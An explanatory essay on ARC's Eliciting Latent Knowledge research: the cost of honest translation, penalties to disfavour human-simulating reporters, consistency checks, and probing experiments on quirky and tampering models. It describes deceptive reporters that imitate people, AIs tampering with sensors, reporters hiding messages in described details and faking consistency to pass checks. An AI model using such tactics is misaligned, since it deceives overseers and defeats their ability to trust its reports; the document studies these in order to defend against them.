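A translator that keeps growing can make a penalty on computation ineffective and still meet the computation limit, as long as it grows no faster than the predictor. But if translation can take more computation than prediction, no honest reporter meets the limit in those cases, and ELK as ARC posed it has no solution for them.

Demski took ARC's argument that direct translation could become arbitrarily complex to mean complex relative to the predictor. Christiano explained that he meant absolute complexity, which grows without bound even if the translator is never more than 0.1% as complex as the predictor. He doubted that this ratio could grow without bound, so he could still hope that training the two together would not be much harder than training the predictor alone.

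### A bound on the translator's size

Christiano's hope depends on his definition of knowledge, which covers only what the predictor uses to lower its loss. Some part of the predictor's computation must then track any fact that it knows. A translator needs a description of that part and a description of what people mean by the question, which suggests a bound:

size of translator ≤ size of the part of the predictor that uses the fact + size of the human model

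Nobody has proved that honest translation will keep needing little computation relative to the predictor. The claim assumes that connecting the two descriptions takes almost no further information, which is far from obvious. Someone with a complete French dictionary and a complete Japanese dictionary still doesn't have a French-Japanese one, although they might be able to work one out with plenty of time.

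The bound is also loose. For a predictor of 10¹³ bits and a human model of 10⁹ bits, the largest translator it allows is slightly larger than the predictor, or about 200 times what a 0.5% limit would allow if it applied to size. ARC needs a translator much smaller than the predictor.

A small translator can still be very hard to find. In the earlier example of a predictor with a million on-off variables, 20 of which determine whether the diamond is in the room, specifying which 20 takes only 338 bits. A complete rule for combining them takes at most 1,048,576 more. The whole translator fits in about 131 kilobytes, but an exhaustive search would take far too long to find it.

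A small translator can also be slow. For example, a short program could contain the human model and search the predictor's state for whatever behaves as people expect diamonds to behave. Its length would hardly depend on the predictor, but it might run for longer than the age of the universe. ARC's conditions limit computation, so this program would fail them even though it satisfies the bound on size.

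### Simple laws and many atoms

The bound is most likely to fail when the predictor is very simple to describe. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that models low-level physics, with a huge number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. Specifying which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond may take a much longer description than the laws themselves.

In the Game of Life, for example, the rules take perhaps 200 bits. In the earlier comparison with 10,000-cell patterns, the translator took 50,000 bits to store five patterns, and the simulator, which contains the human model, took 11,000. The bound therefore allows the translator at most 11,200 bits, less than a quarter of its actual length. A shorter translator could search for patterns that move and collide as people expect, but it would be slower.

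This breaks the bound on size but not necessarily the limit on computation. If the grid has 10¹² cells and the predictor simulates a million steps, it performs 10¹⁸ cell updates. Comparing every position in one snapshot with all 50,000 stored cells takes 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 5% as many. A sensible program would need far fewer operations, because most comparisons would fail after a few cells. A translator can be hundreds of times longer than the laws of physics and still take much less computation than applying those laws to a whole building. That still leaves the computation needed to learn the patterns.

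### Penalising reporters that fit many predictors

Training might still select a long translator if it gave the translator credit for being specific to one predictor. The circuit distillation prior does this, and Christiano and colleagues propose a penalty based on the same idea. If the translator detects a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, its answers will be gibberish with a predictor whose nodes mean something else. The human simulator would still give plausible answers with any predictor that represents the video in the same way.

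They suggest penalising a reporter for the number of predictors it works with, in addition to its length or computation. "Works with" means roughly that its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predicted footage. If K is the reporter's length in bits and N is the number of predictors, the penalty is

K + log₂ N

Here is an invented case with a 1,000-bit predictor, so that there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible predictors.

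| Reporter | Length K | Predictors it works with | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 400 | 2⁶⁰⁰ | 1,000 |
| Human simulator | 150 | 2⁹⁵⁰ | 1,100 |
| Simulator with a stored copy of the predictor | 1,150 | 1 | 1,150 |

The translator's 400 bits determine both how it answers questions and 400 bits of the predictor. The penalty adds 400 bits for the translator's length and subtracts 400 for the part of the predictor it determines, so the two cancel. A penalty on length alone would have clearly favored the simulator.

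The last row shows the obvious way to cheat. This simulator stores a description of one predictor, compares it with the predictor it is given, and gives nonsensical answers if they differ. It works with only that one predictor, so log₂ N is zero. It loses in the table because it has to store 1,000 bits.

When the predictor is simple, the simulator has a lower penalty than the translator. In the Game of Life, a simulator of 11,000 bits can store the rules in another 200, for a total of 11,200. The translator's penalty is at least 50,000, even if it too works with only one predictor. The credit for fitting few predictors cannot exceed the predictor's own description length, here 200 bits. Christiano's proposed bound, if true, would keep the gap between the two reporters within that credit, though the translator would also have to fully determine the predictor.

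Christiano and colleagues still think the penalty has significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they say appears to be the typical case. But even a network with billions of weights may have a much shorter description than its weights suggest. The Alignment Research Center points out that a short program and a random seed are enough to specify AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself. The program only has to contain the rules of the games and the learning algorithm. A cheating simulator could store that program instead of the weights, but a penalty on computation would catch it because it would have to repeat the training to make its comparison. If the predictor instead used simple physical laws, the simulator could make the comparison without that delay.

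### Explanations in place of translations

Christiano and colleagues also suggested looking at why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another, since the translator and the simulator might both pass every consistency check for different reasons. They expected this approach to run into old philosophical problems. In later work, including the glider example, ARC instead looks for the reasons behind the predictor's own behaviour.

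An explanation of this kind has to be specific enough to distinguish a real diamond from a faked picture, but it does not have to be in human language or short enough for a person to read. In the simplest case, one neuron represents whether the diamond is there, and finding that neuron is the hard part of both explaining the footage and translating the predictor's knowledge. So if explanations turned out to require little computation, that would be some evidence that translation does too.

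The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. The initial hope was that explanations would have no more parameters than the models they explain. If so, a random search for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and its explanation would find the explanation no later than the model. A search that improves the model in small steps could improve the explanation alongside it, as long as each change to the explanation was no larger than the corresponding change to the model.

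The Game of Life is a counterexample to this simple version, because explaining a correlation might require a particular pattern of 250 cells, while the rules take only 200 bits to describe. ARC proposes searching for the pattern by running the model. If each cell starts alive or dead with equal probability, a given arrangement of 250 cells appears at a given place with probability 2⁻²⁵⁰, or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶. A pattern that rare can't cause a noticeable correlation. Patterns that form as the grid evolves can be much more common, but if one appears often enough to matter, the model is already simulating enough cells to produce it, and a search with the same amount of computation should find it.

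The repair works for patterns that arise by chance in a simulation. The equivalent search for a network trained on real footage is less clear, and ARC says only that it has found no clear counterexample to the general conjecture.

### Numbers that only look prime

There could also be cases where the predictor's computation differs depending on whether the diamond is safe, but no efficient program can tell the two computations apart. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for such cases in number theory.

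The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random number a below n and finds the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes, and almost every number that passes is prime. The exceptions include the Carmichael numbers, which are not prime but pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because none of its prime factors repeats and because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

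Someone might use this test to search for a large prime with another property. If that property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. A vault's AI can go wrong in the same way if it searches for plans whose footage shows a diamond, because the footage shows one whether the diamond is safe or the picture is faked.

A better test exists for primes. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and so does dividing 2²⁸⁰, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could leave 1 when squared, so the 67 shows that 561 is not prime. The better test takes hardly any extra time, because a computer that reaches 2⁵⁶⁰ by repeated squaring can pass through these smaller powers anyway. It is also only slightly longer to describe. Yet ARC notes that people had no such test until the 1970s, and it knows of no automatic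 way to get from the Fermat test to a better one. Almost all the work of distinguishing the two cases here is in finding the method.

ARC hopes to find a way to write the stronger test with fewer extra parameters than the Fermat test itself has, perhaps by marking which parts of the Fermat test to randomise. That would suggest that training could find both tests in similar time, although one might still be much harder to learn by gradient descent.

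In every example ARC knows of where two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result, there is a known efficient method for telling them apart. But Christiano put only about a 20% chance on the general claim, that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart, having a formal version that is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would apply to every kind of circuit, so a failure to find exceptions is weak evidence for it.

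If the claim is false for the vault, better labels won't help. Trainers could know the truth about every theft and still be unable to train an honest reporter, because no efficient one would exist. Interpretability would fail for the same reason. The owner would lose the diamond even if, as one could argue, such a predictor doesn't really know about the theft and so ELK has not strictly failed. ARC wants to prevent that loss either way, and its fallback options include making it harder to tamper with the sensors than to guard the diamond.

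### Outrageous coincidences

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its belief that explanations exist on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are networks of logic gates that always give different outputs for different inputs.

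The circuits take 3n bits and return 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and in a circuit that behaves randomly, each has a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of producing such an output. With n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance, so the probability that none of them produces such an output is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with this property presumably has some special structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

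ARC conjectures that a single efficient checking program can recognise all such structure. Every circuit with the coincidence should have an explanation that the program accepts, and for 99% of random circuits the program should accept no explanation. The checking time and the explanation's length must be polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. If the 99% were raised to 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

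Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't guarantee that a solution would stay within a limit on computation. It only bounds an explanation's length by a polynomial in the circuit's size. If that polynomial is quadratic, a circuit with 10¹² gates might need an explanation of around 10²⁴ bits. ARC believes that explanations of nearly the same length as the circuit would be enough, but the conjecture doesn't require this. It also puts no limit on the time needed to find an explanation.

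No one has proved or refuted the computational no-coincidence conjecture. ARC thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. ARC did settle a simpler version about counting triangles in random graphs, which turned out to be true for uninteresting reasons. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with one plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) moves the question closer to machine learning by studying randomly initialised networks.

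### Matching random sampling

ARC's newer goal, to match random sampling by analysing a network's weights, comes with a definite budget. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* calls the idea behind it the matching sampling principle. For any weights, there should be an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the weights themselves, which lets an estimator achieve

squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the output

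in about the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take. With ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 runs.

The estimator must not assume that inputs it hasn't tried resemble the ones it has. If a hundred inputs all give an output of 1, sampling estimates an average of 1, but ARC's kind of estimator needs a reason in the network's structure before it draws any conclusion about the remaining inputs. This caution is useful when a network may behave well on every input people test and badly on a rare one they don't. To stop an explanation from just containing the answer, ARC also requires the estimator to handle many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

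A second version of the principle limits the time needed to find the explanation. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant factor more time. ARC says that if the two take equal time, the overhead is 100%, which it considers small compared with avoiding catastrophe. That is far more than the "slightly more computation" of 2021, and the constant factor could be much larger than one.

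ARC has proved a special case, for multilayer perceptrons with random weights, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and estimates averages, correlations and higher-order statistics for each layer in turn. For networks of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of around ε². The basic version of the algorithm matches this, and an improved version takes time proportional to n/ε², provided that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². The proofs cover polynomial activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers).

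The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports experiments on networks with four hidden layers, a width of 256 and the more common ReLU activation function. The best versions of the method beat sampling over computational budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes using less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. They did even better on rare events. With about as much computation as a million samples, the method could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%, whereas a million samples would almost certainly not include the event at all. The method often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise it for real hardware.

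These results show that analysing a network can take less computation than running it many times. They provide little evidence about how much computation it takes to find an explanation, because a random network has no learned structure and the algorithm works without one. Training can make particular high-order statistics important, and the estimator would then need advice about which ones to track.

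The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has partial results for a network with a very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer. It believes the advice fits within the allowed length and that an algorithm could learn it alongside the network. As of its 2025 account, ARC was still looking for an efficient way to turn the advice into an estimate, except when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. In a more recent account, ARC says it doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of finding structure and using it in an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

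The explanation may also have to be built during training. If a network's weights were as obfuscated as the simulators in ARC's replies to contest entrants, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it appears. Developers who skipped this step might be unable to find an explanation later with any reasonable amount of compute.

Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, described its agenda as a bet that explaining an interesting behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have discovered and explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand. He takes this as some reason for optimism about explaining networks found by gradient descent, but he still gives the bet less than even odds.

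## Can imitating the human be made expensive?

Training can still favor the human simulator over a translator that stays within the compute limit, because a penalty on computation depends on which reporter uses less, not on how much either uses relative to the predictor. Researchers have therefore looked for training methods that force the simulator to do extra work that the translator can skip.

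### Questions that only the predictor has solved

Hard inference is the most direct source of extra work. Christiano and colleagues point out that if a person writes a text and encrypts it, an identical person who sees only the encrypted version would need exponential time to recover the text. A machine testing a billion billion keys a second would take about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

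The vault's trusted operator could write such a message and label its contents truthfully. But the predictor can't decode it either, so its internal state contains no answer for a translator to read. Both reporters get the question wrong, and the penalty favours whichever stops computing sooner.

A weaker code may not help. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a large predictor might be able to try them all. But gradient descent will build that search into the predictor only if it improves the forecasts, which it won't if the message never affects the footage. If the vault opens a door whenever the message is "open", the footage shows the door opening, and the simulator gets the answer without breaking the code. To be useful, a question must be about a fact that the predictor has to work out to forecast the footage, but that people can't easily infer from the footage afterwards.

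A long program might make imitating the human take more computation. Suppose the operator runs ten million machine instructions that end with a mechanical arm reaching up through the pedestal and swapping the diamond for a fake. The predictor follows the instructions because it has to predict the faint shadow that the arm casts in one corner of the picture. The operator planned the swap and can label it. A simulator has to trace the instructions itself or search for whatever could have caused the shadow, while the translator can read the arm's position from the predictor's state.

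Even this may not be enough, because translation has to save more time than any other change to the simulator. The simulator could copy the arm's position from the predictor and work out what a person would believe if a second camera had also filmed the arm. It would then get the swap right with little computation, but it would still be wrong about any theft that could fool the imaginary camera too.

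Christiano and colleagues have no set method for producing good questions. If they had to train a reporter at short notice, they would ask highly skilled labellers to devise cases that are as demanding as possible for a bad reporter but easy for anyone who knows what happened. Larger predictors would need harder cases, unless the simulator's computation grew without the labellers' help.

### A person who learns as the predictor grows

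A commenter on ARC's report argued that imitating the human would take more computation as the predictor grows. The simulator imitates a human who has learned as much as AI assistants can teach within the computing budget. A larger predictor comes with a larger budget, so the assistants can teach the human more and the simulator has more to imitate.

Christiano agreed that this could affect both description length and running time, and was more hopeful about running time. Developers may need only a modest number of excellent labels to rule out bad reporters, so they could use a great deal of computation on each. Suppose training the predictor takes as much computation as running it 10¹² times. If the reporter needs 10,000 labels, and the assistants use as much computation on each label as a million runs of the predictor, the labels take the equivalent of 10¹⁰ runs, or 1% of the training computation.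 The simulator and the translator then both have to reach the same conclusions with far less computation than the assistants used, so these labels help only where the predictor has already worked out the answer.

Christiano saw less reason to expect the simulator's description to keep growing. The best picture of the world that people can reach through science may have a fixed upper bound on its complexity. He also imagined the assistants sharing their parameters with the predictor, since separate parameters would add a lot of training time. The assistants may then contain little complexity that the predictor lacks. He did not hold strong views on this, and saw no fundamental difference between the two measures of cost.

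The simulator would also have to grow at least as fast as the translator for a penalty on length to keep favoring the translator. In the earlier example, the translator takes 0.1% as many bits as the predictor and the simulator takes 10⁹ bits, so the two are equally long when the predictor has 10¹² bits. If the simulator then grows with the square root of the predictor's size, it takes 10¹⁰ bits when the predictor reaches 10¹⁴ bits, while the translator takes 10¹¹, so the penalty still selects the simulator.

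Finally, the Alignment Research Center notes that the extra knowledge has to help predict the training data. If a less informed person would give the same labels, the simulator can imitate that person instead.

Some contest entrants proposed trying to close this gap by training on labels from increasingly careful overseers, with each label tagged by the overseer's place in the series. The reporter would then have to reproduce each overseer's mistakes, so imitating one careful person would no longer be enough. ARC replied that the simplest way for the reporter to do this is to model how the labels were produced, given the tag. If developers then use a tag for an overseer far more careful than any in the data, the reporter may treat the unfamiliar tag as a mistake and answer as if it were one.

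### Comparing answers across cases

The human simulator treats each case separately and gives the most convincing answer it can. Trainers could run the same predictor on many inputs and check whether the reporter's answers are consistent with each other.

Suppose a robber hides each theft by raising a screen that shows the camera a film of the diamond in place. The first screen takes a second to go up, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The camera takes 300 pictures a second, or one every 3.3 milliseconds. The ninth screen takes 3.9 milliseconds to go up, so the camera photographs it moving. The tenth takes 2 milliseconds and can go up between two pictures. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator reports a theft each of the first nine times and a safe diamond the tenth.

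One prize-winning entry in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest would penalise a reporter for changing its answers a lot when the world has changed only a little. ARC objected that it is hard to measure how much the world has changed. Trainers could compare the predictor's internal states, but if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" changes the state only slightly even though the new state describes a very different world. The world can also change abruptly, as when a slight difference in a ball's momentum puts it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. In these cases honest answers also change a lot, and the simulator's may change less.

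Christiano and colleagues describe a check that uses statistics from many cases and needs no measure of distance. In their example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. Across all inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

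Some action sequences have an innocent-looking feature, X. For example, they might read the same memory location repeatedly, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and give the vault's AI a way into the camera. The predictor has learned that 49% of cases with X involve tampering. People can notice X but don't understand its significance, so they put the chance of tampering at 1%. For cases with X, the predictor therefore expects the diamond to look safe about 50% of the time, while people expect it to look safe about 2% of the time.

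The simulator combines the predictor's footage with people's explanations. The diamond looks safe in half of these cases, and a person would then think tampering and a successful defence equally likely. That puts each at 25% of all these cases, which gives the first row below.

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |
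| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The simulator reports tampering together with a safe diamond far less often than its other answers suggest. People expect the diamond to look safe in 2% of cases, and they expect both events in 0.01%, which is one in 200 of those. Since the diamond looks safe in half the cases with X, the simulator should report both in 0.25% of the cases with X. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5%, so the true gap is slightly wider than the table shows.

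The gap comes from how people explain evidence. Once tampering explains the safe-looking picture, people have no need to suppose that the vault also stopped the robber. This reasoning is sensible in a single case, but over many cases it makes tampering and successful defence seem to rarely happen together, for no known reason. People can notice this without understanding X. They can see that X makes the diamond look safe 25 times as often as they expected, so it must help with either tampering or defence, but neither would explain why the two so rarely happen together.

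Honest answers can show a similar pattern, for instance if the vault has the resources to do only one of the two things, but the simulator's answers would still show a stronger one. The direction of the correlation also depends on the mistake people make. Suppose they think tampering and a successful defence each have an independent 50% chance, so they expect the diamond to look safe 75% of the time, but it actually looks safe only 10% of the time. The simulator then reports each event in about 6.7% of cases and both in 3.3%, although independence would give 0.4%. Trainers would therefore first find out whether people over- or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe, then penalise the correlation an imitator would produce. They would not need many cases, since in 1,000 cases with X from the first example, the simulator would report both events two or three times, where independence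 predicts about 60.

### Two provers who cannot confer

An imitator could try to fake the right correlations, but it would not know which cases the trainers would compare. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about provers, which try to convince a verifier with little computing power that a claim is true. A single prover can work out its most convincing answers using polynomial space, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It therefore can't convince the verifier of any claim that would take more memory than that to check.

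Lying is much harder for two provers who cannot communicate, just as it is for two suspects questioned in separate rooms. Neither prover knows what the verifier has asked the other, so their false answers have to agree whatever the questions are. In general, even exponential time is not enough to construct such answers.

A reporter answering about one input is like one suspect. With a million possible inputs, the trainers might compare any of about 500 billion pairs, and many more groups of three or more. An honest reporter can ignore these comparisons because its answers all describe the predictor's single model of the world, so honesty might take the least computation. But this is only an analogy, because the theorem depends on carefully designed questions, and nobody has found equivalent ones for a vault.

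### Faking consistency with a smaller model

In the example with X, a reporter could cheat by claiming that tampering happens in 29.3% of cases with X, that the diamond is safe in 29.3%, and that both are true in 8.6%. These figures make the two events independent, and they make the diamond look safe in 50% of cases, as the footage requires. The reporter passes the check even though tampering actually happens in 49% of cases and the diamond is safe in 1%. It would also pass if it swapped those two true figures.

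Christiano and colleagues sketch a general method in which the bad reporter starts with what a person would believe. It then looks for sets of three facts, like X, tampering and safety, where imitation would produce a suspicious correlation, and shifts its answers in the opposite direction without contradicting the footage. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such method always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine what is true. People also seem to rely on other assumptions to choose between consistent stories, for example that simple models that have worked before will probably work again.

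Most of this work involves only the human's model, so it takes little computation compared with a large predictor. The exception is finding out which way people are wrong about X, which seems to require running the predictor on several inputs. But a reporter could use a smaller model for this. Suppose the human's net has N nodes, the smaller model has 2N and the predictor has 10¹² × N. Running the smaller model a million times would process 2 × 10⁶ × N nodes. A translator that processed only 0.01% of the predictor's nodes would process 10⁸ × N, or 50 times as many.

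This assumes that a model only twice the size of the human's can detect the errors that the checks test for. Trainers might find checks that depend on errors only a much larger model would reveal. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some check would give the translator a large advantage.

The checks might also penalise a truthful reporter. People's beliefs contain systematic errors, so its answers will sometimes seem implausible to them. A cheating reporter can overcorrect until its answers look more consistent than the truthful ones. Christiano and colleagues have very little idea whether this rules out the whole approach.

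They also suggest using consistency to shorten the translator. If the predictor models the world as quarks, the translator normally has to specify which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. It could instead specify that a diamond is some arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle, and let a search find an arrangement that fits. If 20 such facts are enough and each takes 50 bits, that part of the translator takes 1,000 bits, however complicated the arrangement is. The simulator still has to contain everything that a person believes about diamonds. But the search may find a rule for when people would believe that a diamond is present, since this rule fits the same facts. The search would need a restriction that excludes such rules, and it isn't clear that a simple one exists.

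### Making the predictor depend on the reporter

Imitating the human could also make a network's predictions less accurate, instead of requiring more computation. *ELK contest submission* (Krakovna, Varma and Kumar) proposes a network that has to rely on its reporter's output to make predictions. A human simulator loses more of the network's information than a translator does. Suppose a thief leaves a faked picture in front of the camera and the picture tears an hour later. If the reporter has passed on only that the diamond is safe, the rest of the network lacks the information to predict the tear.

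The Alignment Research Center replied that a dishonest reporter could pass on the missing information in code, such as through its choice of words. Entrants proposed removing such variation and checking the answers for consistency. ARC then had to imagine a reporter that hides its message in the details of the world it describes. People watching the vault don't know what is happening on the far side of the Moon, so the reporter can give any description of it, and 100 freely chosen yes-or-no details can carry 100 bits. Trainers could avoid irrelevant questions, but where tampering is plausible, the footage always leaves some relevant details uncertain, including whether tampering occurred. ARC was not sure that a reporter could always hide a message this way with a feasible amount of computation, and it awarded prizes to proposals that forced it to assume so.

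In a related design, the predictor hands part of its work to a second AI that reasons with the human's model of the world. A predictor that passes on only what a person would already believe gets no useful work back, so the design seems to give it an incentive to translate honestly. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes a fictional room containing a computer whose output determines what happens next. To predict the next event, the second AI has to carry out the computer's calculation, which can be any calculation the predictor needs. Hubinger found another counterexample to a design of this kind, in which the predictor describes what imaginary extra cameras would show. These descriptions are truthful and useful to the second AI, but they fail whenever the imaginary cameras would be fooled.

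Both designs change the predictor as well as the reporter. If this makes the predictor's forecasts much less accurate, the designs fail ARC's condition on loss even when the reporter is honest.

### Small steps from an honest start

For a small enough predictor, the direct translator may already be the simplest or fastest reporter. Several contest entrants proposed starting with such a predictor, then training a sequence of slightly stronger ones, each with its own reporter, and penalising the difference between each reporter and the one before it. Updating a translator might then take fewer changes than replacing it with a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center connects this to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because staying honest needs only small updates and becoming dishonest would need a large one.

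In the example where the translator takes 0.1% as many bits as the predictor, suppose each predictor is 10¹¹ bits larger than the last. Each step then adds about 10⁸ bits to the translator, a tenth of what a new simulator would take. After the 90 steps from a predictor of 10¹² bits to one of 10¹³, the translator is ten times as long as the simulator, so an ordinary penalty on length would have selected the simulator.

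ARC replies that a predictor may acquire a completely new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, one model might track individual cells and another might track gliders, with no obvious intermediate. The predictor can still change gradually, for example by averaging the two forecasts and giving the new one a weight of 1% at first. But the translator needs a whole new set of rules for the new part, however little weight it has. If those rules take 10¹⁰ bits, adding a simulator for the new part takes a tenth as many. The reporter may then translate the knowledge that the predictor stores in the old way and imitate people when asked about the rest.

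A predictor that uses both models might need to convert between them, for example by turning gliders into cells when it has to simulate an important region in detail. The translator could then reuse that conversion. ARC answers that in the hard cases, where translation is more complex than either model, the predictor might improve its forecasts more by using the same bits for the new model, until that model replaces the old one. So the proposal depends on whether predictors change smoothly in practice, and ARC's counterexample shows only that they might not.

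### Compressing what the reporter sees

Some contest entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state so that a reporter could still answer a large set of questions from it but could not work out what a person would believe. Training could penalise the compressed state for being large, or for letting another AI reconstruct the footage from it.

Efficient codes use few bits for likely answers, and ARC's bad compressor exploits this. If a person who saw the footage would be 98% sure that the diamond is safe, an ideal code based on that belief uses 0.03 bits for "safe" and 5.6 bits for "stolen". The compressor builds a code of this kind from the human simulator's beliefs about all the questions at once, and it copies the simulator's mistakes too. It can throw away everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people, so it compresses better than any method that would help a translator.

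Building this code could take far too much computation. With 300 yes-or-no questions there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible sets of answers, and the most naive version of the compressor has to go through them all, so the Alignment Research Center doubts that its counterexample is always feasible. It expects that in practice the best compressor will do something like translation in some places and something more like imitation in others.

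### Extracting a translator from a dishonest reporter

Such a mixture might be enough if developers can extract the translator from it. Suppose the human simulator uses 100 units of computation per question and the translator alone uses 120. A third reporter combines the translator with a shortcut, answering "yes" as soon as it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. It averages 80 units, so training with the computation penalty selects it. If the computation limit allowed 120 units, developers could remove the shortcut and run the translator alone, but they would first have to know which shortcuts the reporter had learned.

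Christiano and colleagues suggest using imitative generalization to find out. A person with AI assistants, like the reporter, would try to answer the training questions with the lowest total loss, including the penalty for computation. The developers would search for information that helped the person lower this loss. In the example, the most helpful information would be the translator and the shortcut. The developers would then ask the same person to use that information to answer as truthfully as possible, and the person could leave out the shortcut.

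This works only if the search finds strategies at least as good as those that gradient descent would build into an ordinary reporter. People's existing knowledge of the world should help the search, but it has to express each strategy in a form that people can use, which may take more computation than building the strategy directly into a network. If the translator is a set of numbers that nobody can interpret, the person may not be able to tell it apart from the shortcut.

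## What experiments on trained models show about the cost of reading out knowledge

Developers need elaborate methods for finding a translator only if honest translation is hard in the models they build. The bound on a translator's size is unproved, but experiments can measure how large a reporter must be for current models. In most of these experiments, researchers plant a falsehood or a secret in a language model so that they know the right answer.

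### Reading past a wrong answer

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a question contained the name "Alice" and wrongly, according to a rule, when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, the rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so 34 + 21 = 65 counted as true and 34 + 21 = 55 as false. The researchers made 96 such models from eight existing ones, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and used 12 sets of questions with known answers.

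The reporters in these experiments were linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in one layer of the model's internal state by a weight and adds up the results. A basic probe for Mistral 7B has about 4,000 weights, less than a millionth of the model's roughly 7 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on at most 4,000 questions and took almost no computation to run.

A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn either what is true or what the model is about to output, since the two agree. They differ on Bob's questions, so the experiment can distinguish a probe that reads the model's knowledge from one that copies its answers. In the hardest version, Mallen and colleagues trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random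 false one, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on the right answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, closing about three quarters of the gap between them.

Early layers contained little useful information, probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, and probes on later layers sometimes copied the model's output. A penalty on the probe's size would not separate these cases, because a probe that reads Bob's answer is as small as one that reads the truth. Such a probe is too small to contain a model of Bob, but it can still read his answer if the larger model has already computed it.

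Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on familiar questions as it did at the best layer. This resembles ARC's proposed penalty on computation, since a probe on an earlier layer needs less of the predictor's computation. The rule favoured the truth here, but the way the researchers made the models may have helped. They started with models that could already do much of the task and usually trained only a small add-on to produce Bob's errors. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best method closed 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same models with add-ons. In ARC's example, the robber hacks the camera first, which settles what people will believe before the truth is settled, so a rule that favours early information would select the wrong reporter.

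### Fake diamonds in Python

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built a test closer to ARC's vault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each example is a short Python program that puts a diamond in a vault, lets a protector and a robber act, and then measures the contents in three ways: maximum shine, maximum hardness and a printed description. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, but the protector has rewritten the vault's code so that the shine measurement and the description still indicate a diamond.

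The researchers trained a model with 350 million parameters to predict the measurements, using 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 others, a tenth of which had a missing diamond and three false measurements. They withheld the truth about the 20,000 programs during training and used it to test whether a reporter rated real diamonds above fake ones. A reporter that only repeated the measurements would rate both the same.

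The other three datasets used models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. One contained stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit and may try to fool an auditor. GPT-4 judged whether the AI would really make the money, and these judgements served as the true answers. A probe trained on them was almost perfect, so this information was easy to read from the model. No method that lacked the true answers did nearly as well, and some probes trained only on trusted stories did worse than chance, rating fake profits as more genuine than real ones.

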